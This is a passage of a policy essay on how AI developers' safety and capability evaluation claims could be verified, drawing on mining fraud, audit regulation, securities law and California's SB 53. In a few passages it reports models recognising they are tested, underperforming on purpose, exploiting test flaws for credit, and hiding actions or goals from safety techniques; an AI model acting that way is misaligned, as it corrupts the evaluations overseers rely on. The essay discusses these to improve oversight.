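The fraud unraveled in March 1997, when the American company Freeport-McMoRan drilled next to Bre-X's holes and found almost no gold. Strathcona Mineral Services, a Canadian consulting firm, drilled its own holes and confirmed the tampering in May.

An outsider who regrades a developer's transcripts would be in the same position as those engineers. Regrading can reveal bad scoring, but not whether the transcripts came from a version of the model that customers will never use. Someone has to run the test again on the released version to find that out. Deleting the transcripts, like failing to keep drill cores, would leave outsiders nothing to check.

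After Bre-X, the Toronto Stock Exchange and the Ontario Securities Commission set up a task force, and in 2001 Canada introduced National Instrument 43-101, which requires a named "qualified person" to take responsibility for a company's technical claims about a deposit. That person normally has to visit the site and verify the data. For some reports, including the first resource estimate for an important property, the qualified person must be independent of the company.

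The SEC adopted a similar system in 2018, in subpart 1300 of Regulation S-K. The qualified person needs at least five years of relevant experience and must belong to a recognized professional organization that can discipline its members. This person signs a technical report, or an outside firm of experts signs it in its own name, and the company files it. The qualified person may be an employee if the company discloses that. If the estimate appears in a registration statement, investors can sue the signer as well as the company.

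Both countries also make companies grade their estimates by confidence. The last column below gives an invented equivalent for a developer that claims its model gives little help with making a weapon.

| Grade | Evidence for the gold | What it can support | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | Limited sampling | No reserve (the part of a deposit that the company can profitably mine) | Written test questions only |
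| Indicated | Adequate sampling | A "probable" reserve, if mining would pay | One controlled study with human participants |
| Measured | Conclusive sampling | A "proven" reserve, if mining would pay | Several studies, at least one of them repeated by an outsider |

Canada's rule forbids companies to add inferred gold to the other categories, which would hide how weak the evidence is for part of the total. A developer could likewise refuse to base a release decision on "inferred" safety, but should still treat weak evidence of danger as a warning. The mining rules restrict the use of weak evidence for more gold because companies are tempted to overstate how much they have, whereas AI developers are usually tempted to understate danger.

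Approval by a qualified expert doesn't settle every dispute, because qualified experts can study the same deposit and disagree. In 2013 Strathcona, the firm that had confirmed the Bre-X fraud, resigned from a sampling project for Pretium Resources in British Columbia because it thought another consultant's gold estimate was invalid. The sample then produced almost 5,900 ounces against a target of 4,000. But after the mine opened, its ore was poorer than the company had forecast.

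AI evaluators disagree at least as much, and no professional body can expel a careless one. They also have to worry about evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently, a problem that people drilling for gold don't have.

### What outside evaluators disclose about themselves

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organizations. They scored nine elements of each report from 0 (absent) to 2 (comprehensive), judging disclosure rather than the quality of the evaluation. The overall average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators tested (1.25). They scored lowest on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and on "integrity" (0.15), which covers who chose the evaluators, who paid them and what conflicts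 of interest they had.

Seven of the reports in their table came from outside evaluators: Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. These averaged about 1.0, against 0.8 for the developers' own reports, but all seven scored zero on integrity. Independence is the main reason to trust an outside evaluator, but none of the seven reports gave readers a way to assess it. None of the 20 reports listed which changes to the model would make its findings out of date.

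The sample is small, and a three-point scale is crude. Some of the evaluators may have had no conflict to disclose, but a reader can't distinguish them from evaluators that had one and didn't disclose it.

In May 2026 OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which advises outside evaluators to begin by stating which claim a test supports. The claim could be that a model can do something, that its safeguards resist a certain attack, or that it beats another model under equivalent conditions. Each claim needs a different test setup. A capability test should use the strongest tools and the largest budget that a capable user would reasonably have, while a comparison needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model.

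The token budget can change a test result a great deal. In one AISI cyber test, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at 100 million. OpenAI says a score like this is only a lower bound and that the evaluator should say so. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of one success. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time and each try costs $50. An attacker needs 20 tries on average, so a success costs about $1,000, which sounds more alarming than a 95% failure rate.

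The playbook also lists problems evaluators should look for, including refusals, broken tasks, leaked questions, deliberate underperformance and models that get credit by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. After reviewers excluded successes that relied on such flaws, the estimate fell to about six hours.

The playbook gives good technical advice that would fix many of the faults in published scores if evaluators followed it. But it mostly covers the parts of a report that Staufer and colleagues found evaluators already disclosed best. It doesn't discuss who pays or selects the evaluator, how much time the evaluator gets, or whether it may publish a bad result. A company that depends on evaluators' reports is also an odd choice to write their rules. US auditors largely wrote their own standards for public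 company audits until 2002, when Congress gave the job to the PCAOB.

### A cyber test with its conditions attached

AISI's latest cyber test shows how an outside body can report a striking result along with the test conditions. In November 2026, AISI staff had GPT-6.2 Astra try to break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

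Some of the conditions make the result more impressive. AISI's earlier networks contained a weakness for models to find, but Zero Energy had no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI worked on the network for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

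Other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) repeats in its abstract that the results therefore don't reflect performance in public use. The abstract is the right place for this warning because many readers never get past it.

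GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's planned twelfth run. A reader who distrusts the exclusion can count that run as a failure, which gives GPT-6 Astra a success rate of 92%. Even with 12 successes in 12 runs, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends from about 74% to 100%.

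The "five hours" in the headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both figures are accurate, and because AISI published the median, readers can see how much faster the headline run was than a typical one.

AISI also concluded that the results support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models' cyber abilities. This is fairly close to an audit opinion, because an outsider is commenting on the developer's judgment. AISI tested a pre-release version from November 10 to 13 but published its full account on December 1, two weeks after the launch, so people who read the system card on launch day did not have it.

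### Access, payment and secrecy

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for closing these gaps. It proposes that private auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, including training records and interviews with staff. It defines four levels of assurance, the first of which matches the best current practice. At level 2, which it recommends that the most advanced developers adopt soon, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception, but the paper says levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

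They also want an audit's findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Yearly audits suit financial accounts, which describe a finished period, but a developer can change a model the week after its audit. Several of the contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and would probably gain business from the plan. The plan should therefore be examined carefully, though this conflict of interest isn't much of a reason to reject it.

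Developers currently give outside evaluators access mostly on a voluntary basis. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence when an assessment based on private information happens, what it covers and what the public sees. The schedule can be tight. Apollo, for example, had three days with GPT-6 Astra. A developer that finds an evaluator difficult can stop inviting it, whereas a public company with a difficult auditor still can't publish its annual report without an audit.

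Companies still pay their own auditors, and financial auditing has reduced the resulting conflict of interest but never eliminated it. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen had a lot to lose by objecting to the accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, and required the lead partner on each audit to rotate. Congress did not require companies to change audit firms, but it ordered a study of the idea.

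The best evidence that auditors' findings depend on who pays them comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central fund. Other inspectors sometimes rechecked these auditors' readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to payment. Still, a similar fund for AI evaluators looks practical. Mandatory fees from public companies already fund the PCAOB, and a fee on large developers could work the same way.

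Secrecy also makes some numbers hard to check. The security company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and publishing the solutions could give attackers working tools. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium, 39% on Hard and 0% on Elite. The model did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, perhaps because of chance or a few mislabeled tasks, but readers can't investigate without seeing the tasks. The STREAM checklist's solution, confirmation by an independent body, would help.

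Test questions also have to stay secret from the developer, which could otherwise train on them, even by accident. An evaluator that runs a private test on the developer's servers reveals the questions to the developer. Contracts can forbid the developer from keeping them, and evaluators can write new versions for each model, though this makes results somewhat harder to compare over time.

Inspections of auditors have had a problem similar to leaked test questions. Staff at KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and the firm reworked the files for some of those audits to improve its inspection results. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

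The PCAOB's inspections also show that ordinary audits are imperfect. In 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, and in 2024 the figure fell to 39%. Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a weak audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Nobody inspects AI evaluators, so no similar figure can be calculated for them.

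### The quickest check to adopt

Signed certification could come first, because it needs no new agency, profession or test. A developer could put a statement like this invented one in its next system card:

> I have reviewed the results in this card, and they match our saved records. We have listed every change we made to a public benchmark and every task we left out. I know of no other result that would make these misleading.

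The chief executive and the head of evaluations should both sign the statement, since the head of evaluations is more likely to know about an awkward result. The statement's last sentence matters most. The hypothetical developer that advertised 98% resistance knew that 15% of attackers succeeded within ten tries, so its head of evaluations couldn't honestly sign.

If no law backs the certificate, someone who signs a false one might lose only their reputation or job. A signer can also avoid unwelcome results by not asking for the tests that would produce them. The certificate would be much stronger if the developer also promised to keep its transcripts for several years, so that someone could check the certificate against them later.

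Machine-readable tags could be introduced almost as quickly. A developer could publish a data file listing the model version, number of attempts, safeguards and grader for every score, though the files would be far more useful if developers agreed on a format. An outside expert could regrade 60 short transcripts in a few days, so outside regrading could start within months for tests that are safe to share. Compulsory audits under a public overseer would take much longer because they need legislation, and California's legislators removed audit requirements from their AI transparency bill before passing it.

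## Does securities law already reach system cards?

A false certificate in a system card could already have legal consequences if the developer sells shares. US law punishes companies that mislead investors, whether or not the statement appears in an SEC filing, and several of the largest AI developers are now part of listed companies. No court appears to have applied that law to a system card yet, so the best guides are older cases about technical documents and newer ones about AI products.

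### What investors and the SEC have to prove

An investor who sues under Rule 10b-5 has to prove a material falsehood or half-truth, scienter, a connection with the purchase or sale of a security, reliance, and a financial loss that the falsehood caused. The SEC can enforce the same rule without proving reliance or loss. It only has to prove negligence under section 17(a)(2) of the 1933 Act, which forbids obtaining money by misleading people in an offer or sale of securities. Section 11 of the same Act lets investors sue over errors in a registration statement.

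| | Investor, Rule 10b-5 | SEC, Rule 10b-5 | SEC, section 17(a)(2) | Investor, section 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Intent or recklessness | Intent or recklessness | Negligence | None, if the defendant is the company |
| Reliance | Yes, but courts often presume it | No | No | Usually no |
| Loss | Investor must prove the falsehood caused it | No | No | Company must prove that something else caused it |
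| Statements covered | Any statement connected with a purchase or sale | Same | Statements used to obtain money in an offer or sale | The registration statement |

Scienter is often the hardest element for investors. Their complaint has to give facts that make intent or recklessness at least as likely as an innocent explanation, usually before they can see any internal documents. Suppose an engineer at the invented developer knows that 15% of attackers succeeded within ten tries, but the executives who approved the card saw only the advertised 98% resistance to attacks. Courts mostly look at what the people who made or approved a statement knew, so the investors could well lose. They would have a much better case if the head of evaluations had signed for the numbers.

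Reliance is easier to prove when a company's shares trade on a large exchange. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court let judges presume that the market price reflects a company's public statements, so that anyone who buys at that price relies on them indirectly. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement had no effect on the price. A false number can affect the price by keeping it from falling as well as by pushing it up.

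Section 11 is much stricter, because a company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't. Suppose an investor pays $100 for a share in an offering whose registration statement contains a material error, and the share is worth $70 when the investor sues. The starting point for damages is $30. If the company proves that $12 of the fall came from a general drop in technology shares, the investor gets $18.

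### Is a system card a statement to investors?

Section 11 would cover a benchmark score that a developer repeats in its prospectus, but not normally a system card on the developer's website. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated November 9, 2026, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. SEC rules let a company preparing to go public keep publishing the kind of factual information it regularly gives customers, so the card probably wasn't part of the offering documents.

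Rule 10b-5 reaches further because it applies to statements made "in connection with" the purchase or sale of a security, and courts read that phrase broadly. In SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur (1968), the Second Circuit held that the rule covers public statements that would reasonably be expected to influence investors, even if the company isn't trading its own shares.

A case about an epilepsy drug comes closer to system cards. Carter-Wallace had advertised its drug Felbatol in medical journals, and investors claimed the advertisements hid its dangers. The trial judge thought advertisements for doctors had nothing to do with buying shares. In 1998 the Second Circuit disagreed, reasoning that stock analysts might use detailed technical advertisements to value a drug company. The investors would have to show that market professionals had used the Felbatol advertisements. They later lost because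 they hadn't adequately alleged scienter.

The SEC's case against the software company SolarWinds involved a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described its password practices and access controls for customers. In 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claim over this document proceed, partly because investors could read the website too. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so the claim never went to trial.

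Investors use benchmark scores. The investment research company PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic 9.0 for the durability of its competitive advantage and cited SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. The Carter-Wallace investors needed this kind of evidence. A court would probably find that a capability score in a listed developer's system card meets the "in connection with" requirement. It might find the same for a safety rate, but investors would need to find an analyst who had used one.

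### Which developers does the law cover?

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the offering for ordinary investors. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had listed in mid-June.

| Developer | Status in December 2026 | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|
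| Anthropic | Listed in November 2026 | Section 11 for its prospectus, Rule 10b-5 for other statements |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed in June 2026 | Same, but through SpaceX |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, long listed | Mainly Rule 10b-5 |
| Meta | Long listed | Mainly Rule 10b-5 |
| OpenAI | Private, but sells shares to investors | Rule 10b-5 and section 17(a), but no regular reports to the SEC |

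People buy and sell OpenAI's shares even though no exchange lists them. In August, MSCI's *Private Company Insights* (2026) ranked OpenAI first among the ten private companies with the most activity. Someone who bought OpenAI shares because of a false benchmark score could sue under Rule 10b-5, but probably couldn't use the presumption of reliance, which depends on an efficient public market. Without it, the buyer would have to show they knew about the score and acted on it.

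The same false number could also be material at one company and immaterial at another. Alphabet earns most of its revenue from advertising, so its shareholders might not care if Google overstated how well a Gemini model resists attacks. Anthropic's business is selling access to its models, so a similar error would be much more likely to matter to its investors.

### What Anthropic told investors

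The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which includes its prospectus, has the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. The SEC's permission to sell the shares therefore doesn't mean that it has checked any claim about Claude.

According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that Claude models are increasingly able to get around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their actions or goals. It said its ability to measure how aligned the models are "may decline as a result".

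This disclosure is useful because it warns investors that the measurements behind a system card's numbers could get worse. But if Anthropic's staff already believed that the measurements had become less reliable, the word "may" would have the same fault as American Express's warning about its high-yield debt. An investor could then sue under section 11 without proving that anyone meant to mislead.

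The prospectus also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A court would probably not find a prospectus misleading for omitting that estimate, since it is already public.

Commentators disagree about how frank Anthropic's S-1 is. Nolan describes its warnings as perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic downplays the danger "quite a lot" and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. Both views are understandable, because the warnings are extreme for a share offering but milder than what Anthropic's leaders have said elsewhere.

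### A safety threshold in three drafts

The clearest sign that securities law affects safety disclosure is a paragraph that Anthropic rewrote twice in about two weeks. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of progress at the normal rate in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

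Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the drafts with the Mythos 5.2 system card:

| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original prospectus | It might not notice a major acceleration until afterward. |
| November 2 | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold. |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model doesn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". |
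| November 10 | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. |

As Zinner points out, the card and the second amendment don't contradict each other, because the card is about one model and the amendment is about the company's research as a whole. But someone who read only the card would have got the wrong impression of how close Anthropic thought it was. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anyone reading the share documents would have seen it, but a biosecurity official or journalist who followed Anthropic's safety publications could easily have missed it.

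The November 2 draft also fixed a common fault in risk warnings. In the original, Anthropic warned that it might miss an acceleration. In the new version, it disclosed that it already had. It isn't clear why Anthropic changed the sentence. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, sees the amendment as an update of the accounts, not a response to questions from SEC staff. The company's lawyers may have reread the risk factors with section 11 in mind.

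Still, the determination contains very little that anyone could check. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. The 1995 safe harbor excludes initial offerings, so it couldn't protect this forecast, but the forecast is so general that it would be very hard to prove false.

The evidence behind it is also mostly private. Anthropic's August risk report estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures, according to Zinner. "Less than 2" and "1.97" are both accurate, but a reader would worry much more about the second, because a small measurement error would put it above two.

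METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. It considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking they hadn't. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a serious reason, and securities law generally lets companies keep trade secrets as long as what they publish isn't misleading.

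### Nate and the 90% claim

The SEC has already brought cases over AI numbers, though the products involved barely used AI. Nate, a private company, made a shopping app that was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on other companies' websites. According to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised over $42 million by misleading investors about how the app worked. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reports that he allegedly claimed automation rates above 90% when the real rate was "essentially zero". Contract workers typed in the orders, and engineers allegedly stood by during demonstrations to complete the test purchases.

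The Department of Justice brought a criminal case over the same conduct. It alleges that Saniger restricted access to an internal dashboard that showed the automation rate and told staff the data was a "trade secret". Neither case appears to have led to a plea, trial or judgment so far.

Nate matters for AI developers mainly because it was a private company. The SEC charged its founder, Saniger, under both Rule 10b-5 and section 17(a), and it could bring a similar case against OpenAI before the company lists its shares. If prosecutors prove their allegation about the dashboard, it would also show that Saniger knew the true number. Investors struggle to prove that kind of knowledge when a developer's test results are private.

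### Presto's four automation rates

Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In investor presentations in 2022 and 2023, it reported "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) found that the rates measured only the share of orders completed without help from restaurant staff. They didn't account for workers in places such as the Philippines and India, who entered most or all of the orders on the version that used Presto's own technology. The largest customer's restaurants used another company's technology, and Presto hadn't verified that company's data.

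| What Presto or the SEC measured | Share of orders |
|---|---|
| "Automated order completion" at the largest customer, using the supplier's technology | 95–99% |
| Orders without help from restaurant staff, average for Presto's own technology | 85% |
| Orders that no human entered, newest version of Presto's technology | About 30% |
| Orders that no human entered, original version of Presto's technology | 0% |

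"Automation rate" could describe any of the first three figures. Presto's executives knew the term was confusing. In January 2023, one of them objected that the company was giving investors a figure above 95% when "AI is doing NONE of the work".

Presto's attempt to correct the record was also confusing. In November 2023 it disclosed that over 70% of orders needed a human agent. A month later it explained that this figure applied only to the few restaurants testing its newest version, and that the other restaurants using Presto's own technology usually needed a human agent for 100% of orders.

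The SEC found that Presto had violated section 17(a)(2), which doesn't require proof that anyone intended to deceive. To show that the figures were material, it pointed to a stock analyst who had taken them to mean that no humans helped at all, and who would have considered the truth when rating the shares. It also faulted Presto for having no established process for checking what went into its SEC filings. Presto settled without admitting or denying most of the findings. The SEC ordered it not to violate the law again but imposed no fine, after considering the company's poor finances.

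Presto is the most useful precedent for system cards because the misleading part was the definition. A developer that reports an "attack success rate" without defining "attack" or "success" takes a similar risk, especially if its staff have warned that readers will misunderstand the term. The SEC also faulted Presto for lacking checks, which would matter to a listed developer that copies scores from its system card into an annual report.

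### Investor suits over AI claims

Private suits have also become more common. Cornerstone Research, a consulting company that tracks securities class actions, counted 7 AI-related filings in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. These counts include any suit in which AI is central to the allegations, and many of the suits are about whether a company really used AI or how much money it would make from it.

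An AI claim becomes riskier once a company puts it in a registration statement, as a case against GigaCloud shows. Investors alleged that the company, which runs an online marketplace for furniture and other bulky goods, falsely described its use of AI in logistics in its offering documents. In 2025 a federal judge in New York let 1933 Act claims about AI proceed. The dispute was about whether the company used AI, not about a score.

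*Dunn v. Upstart* (2026) is closer to a benchmark dispute because it concerns the accuracy of a working AI model used in lending. Accuracy is harder to argue about than whether workers in another country typed in an order. A lending model's mistakes show up only when borrowers fail to repay, which may happen because the economy got worse. Someone challenging a benchmark score would have similar trouble telling an unlucky test from a misleading one.

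No investor suit or published SEC comment letter appears to rely on a system card or benchmark score. This isn't strong evidence that legal claims based on them would fail. Anthropic has been listed for only a few weeks, and its share price would probably have to fall before anyone had a reason to sue. SEC staff wait at least 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect before publishing their letters on it, so any questions they asked about Claude's performance wouldn't be public before mid-December.

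### Why this law suits safety numbers poorly

Only people who bought or sold a security can sue under Rule 10b-5, a limit the Supreme Court confirmed in 1975. If an attacker steals patient records from a hospital that relied on a false attack success rate in a system card, neither the hospital nor its patients have a claim under the rule. A shareholder in the developer who never used the model might have one if the share price fell when the truth came out.

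The share price might not fall by enough to prove that a false safety number caused the drop. Investors usually hire a statistician to test whether a fall was larger than the share's ordinary daily movements. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and its share price typically varies by about 3% a day. By the usual 95% standard, only a move of around 6% or more is statistically significant. If the price fell by 2% when the market learned that a safety number was false, shareholders would lose $20 billion and might still be unable to show that the false number was the reason.

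Some errors would barely affect a developer's share price. A developer could understate how much its model helps people make a biological weapon, and investors might reasonably conclude that the error won't change next year's sales. The law would then treat the error as immaterial, however much it mattered to a government deciding which countermeasures to buy. Errors in tests of less profitable uses, or of languages with few paying customers, could be immaterial for the same reason.

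Investors may welcome results that worry the public. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's prospectus makes AI that improves AI the core of its business plan, meeting the research threshold is good news for shareholders as well as a safety warning. If a developer concealed that its model had become much better at AI research, and the share price jumped when the truth came out, the people with a securities claim would be those who sold before the disclosure. The plaintiffs in *Basic* had likewise sold their shares before the merger that the company denied discussing.

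The SEC has fewer of these problems because it doesn't have to prove reliance or loss. It also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million, which gives an evaluator inside the company a reason to report a false number or a suppressed test result. But the SEC would still have to show that the number or result mattered to investors. It also has to choose its cases, and it would be unlikely to choose one about a false safety number that never affected anyone's investment.

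## What do AI transparency and consumer protection laws add?

Securities law does little for people who never bought a share but are harmed by a false safety number. AI transparency laws cover some of these cases because they apply to developers' statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not investors care about them. Consumer protection law covers others because it applies to what a company tells its customers. So far, neither kind of law requires developers to use the same measurement methods.

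### What California requires developers to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analyzed the bill in its final weeks.

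Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, giving basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can include all of this in its system card.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

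According to the committee, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A large developer could probably satisfy the part about risk without reporting any test results, as in this invented example: "We tested the model for chemical, biological and cyber risks. It stayed below our thresholds. Two outside groups took part."

The law contains something like a baseline. A risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't dismiss a danger because a competitor's model gives the same help. That argument would let risk rise a little with each release. But the law doesn't require a developer to test how well people do with only an internet search, or to publish the results.

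SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets risk thresholds, tests models against them, and chooses safeguards. For example, if a framework promises to judge resistance to weapons requests by the attack success rate after 15 attempts, and the developer instead approves a model based on its single-attempt rate, the state could sue. This requirement is the closest the law comes to a defined metric, but the developer writes the definition and has a reason to keep it vague. The developer can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

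Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could then compare the two versions.

### The ban on misleading statements

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how the developers manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The state does not have to prove that anyone bought shares, relied on the statement or lost money.

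A developer that understated how much its model helps people make a biological weapon would be an obvious target under SB 53, even if the error were immaterial to investors. But the ban would not usually cover a false figure for how often attackers hijack a model with access to an office inbox, because stolen email rarely injures 50 people or costs $1 billion.

Under California Business and Professions Code *§ 22757.15* (2025), only large developers face the civil penalty, which depends on severity and is capped at $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it. OpenAI, with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, takes in $1 million roughly every ten minutes. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit would be embarrassing, but the penalty alone probably wouldn't deter a large developer.

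The attorney general's staff would also need technical skill to challenge a test result. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

A false statement doesn't violate the ban if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. This exception is broader than the 1995 securities safe harbor because it covers statements of fact as well as forecasts, but narrower because a sincere statement must also be reasonable. The examples in this table are invented, and the last two columns are predictions.

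| False statement about weapons risk | 1995 safe harbor | California's exception |
|---|---|---|
| A test result is wrong because of a grading error that careful checks missed | Not covered, because it is a statement of fact | Protected |
| A test result is wrong because nobody checked the grader | Not covered | Probably not protected |
| Managers don't believe their own forecast but attach specific warnings | Probably protected | Not protected |
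| Managers sincerely believe a forecast that has no real basis | Protected, because they don't know it is false | Probably not protected |

California's test is close to negligence, the standard the SEC has to meet under section 17(a)(2). That seems about right for a system card, because it largely protects a careful developer from liability for honest mistakes without excusing one that missed errors because it never checked its grader. The test's weak point is the word "reasonable", since AI testing has few settled standards to judge a developer against, and no court appears to have interpreted the exception yet.

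### What the legislature removed

The committee lists changes that legislators made to meet opponents' objections. Several of them affect the numbers in a system card:

| Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 | No audits |
| Maximum penalty of $10 million | Maximum penalty of $1 million |
| Ban on misleading statements without the exception | Exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
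| Extra duties above $100 million in revenue | Extra duties above $500 million |
| Public risk assessments for models used inside the company | Confidential summaries sent to the state's emergency office |

Dropping the audits probably did the most damage. Without an auditor, the attorney general will mostly learn of a misleading number from a whistleblower, an outside evaluator or the developer itself. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a violation, but legislators removed the same protection for contractors.

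Some business groups thought the final version of SB 53 was still too harsh. Three of them, quoted in a floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025), called a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. In a letter supporting the bill, Anthropic argued that competition might otherwise push developers to cut back their disclosures. It also said that the bill would formalize what many leading developers already did, which suggests that SB 53 does more to keep system cards from getting worse than to improve them.

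### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came about a month after it took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated its cybersecurity risk "High", a first for the company. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that risk level against misaligned behavior, such as deception or sabotage, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

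Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied by calling the framework's wording "ambiguous." The company said the framework required the safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, based on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

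The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

An obvious weakness of OpenAI's explanation is that the company published its interpretation in the same system card that announced the risk rating. A company that finds an ambiguity in its own rule just as the rule becomes inconvenient invites suspicion, even if its reading is correct. OpenAI would have been much more convincing if it had clarified the framework before testing the model.

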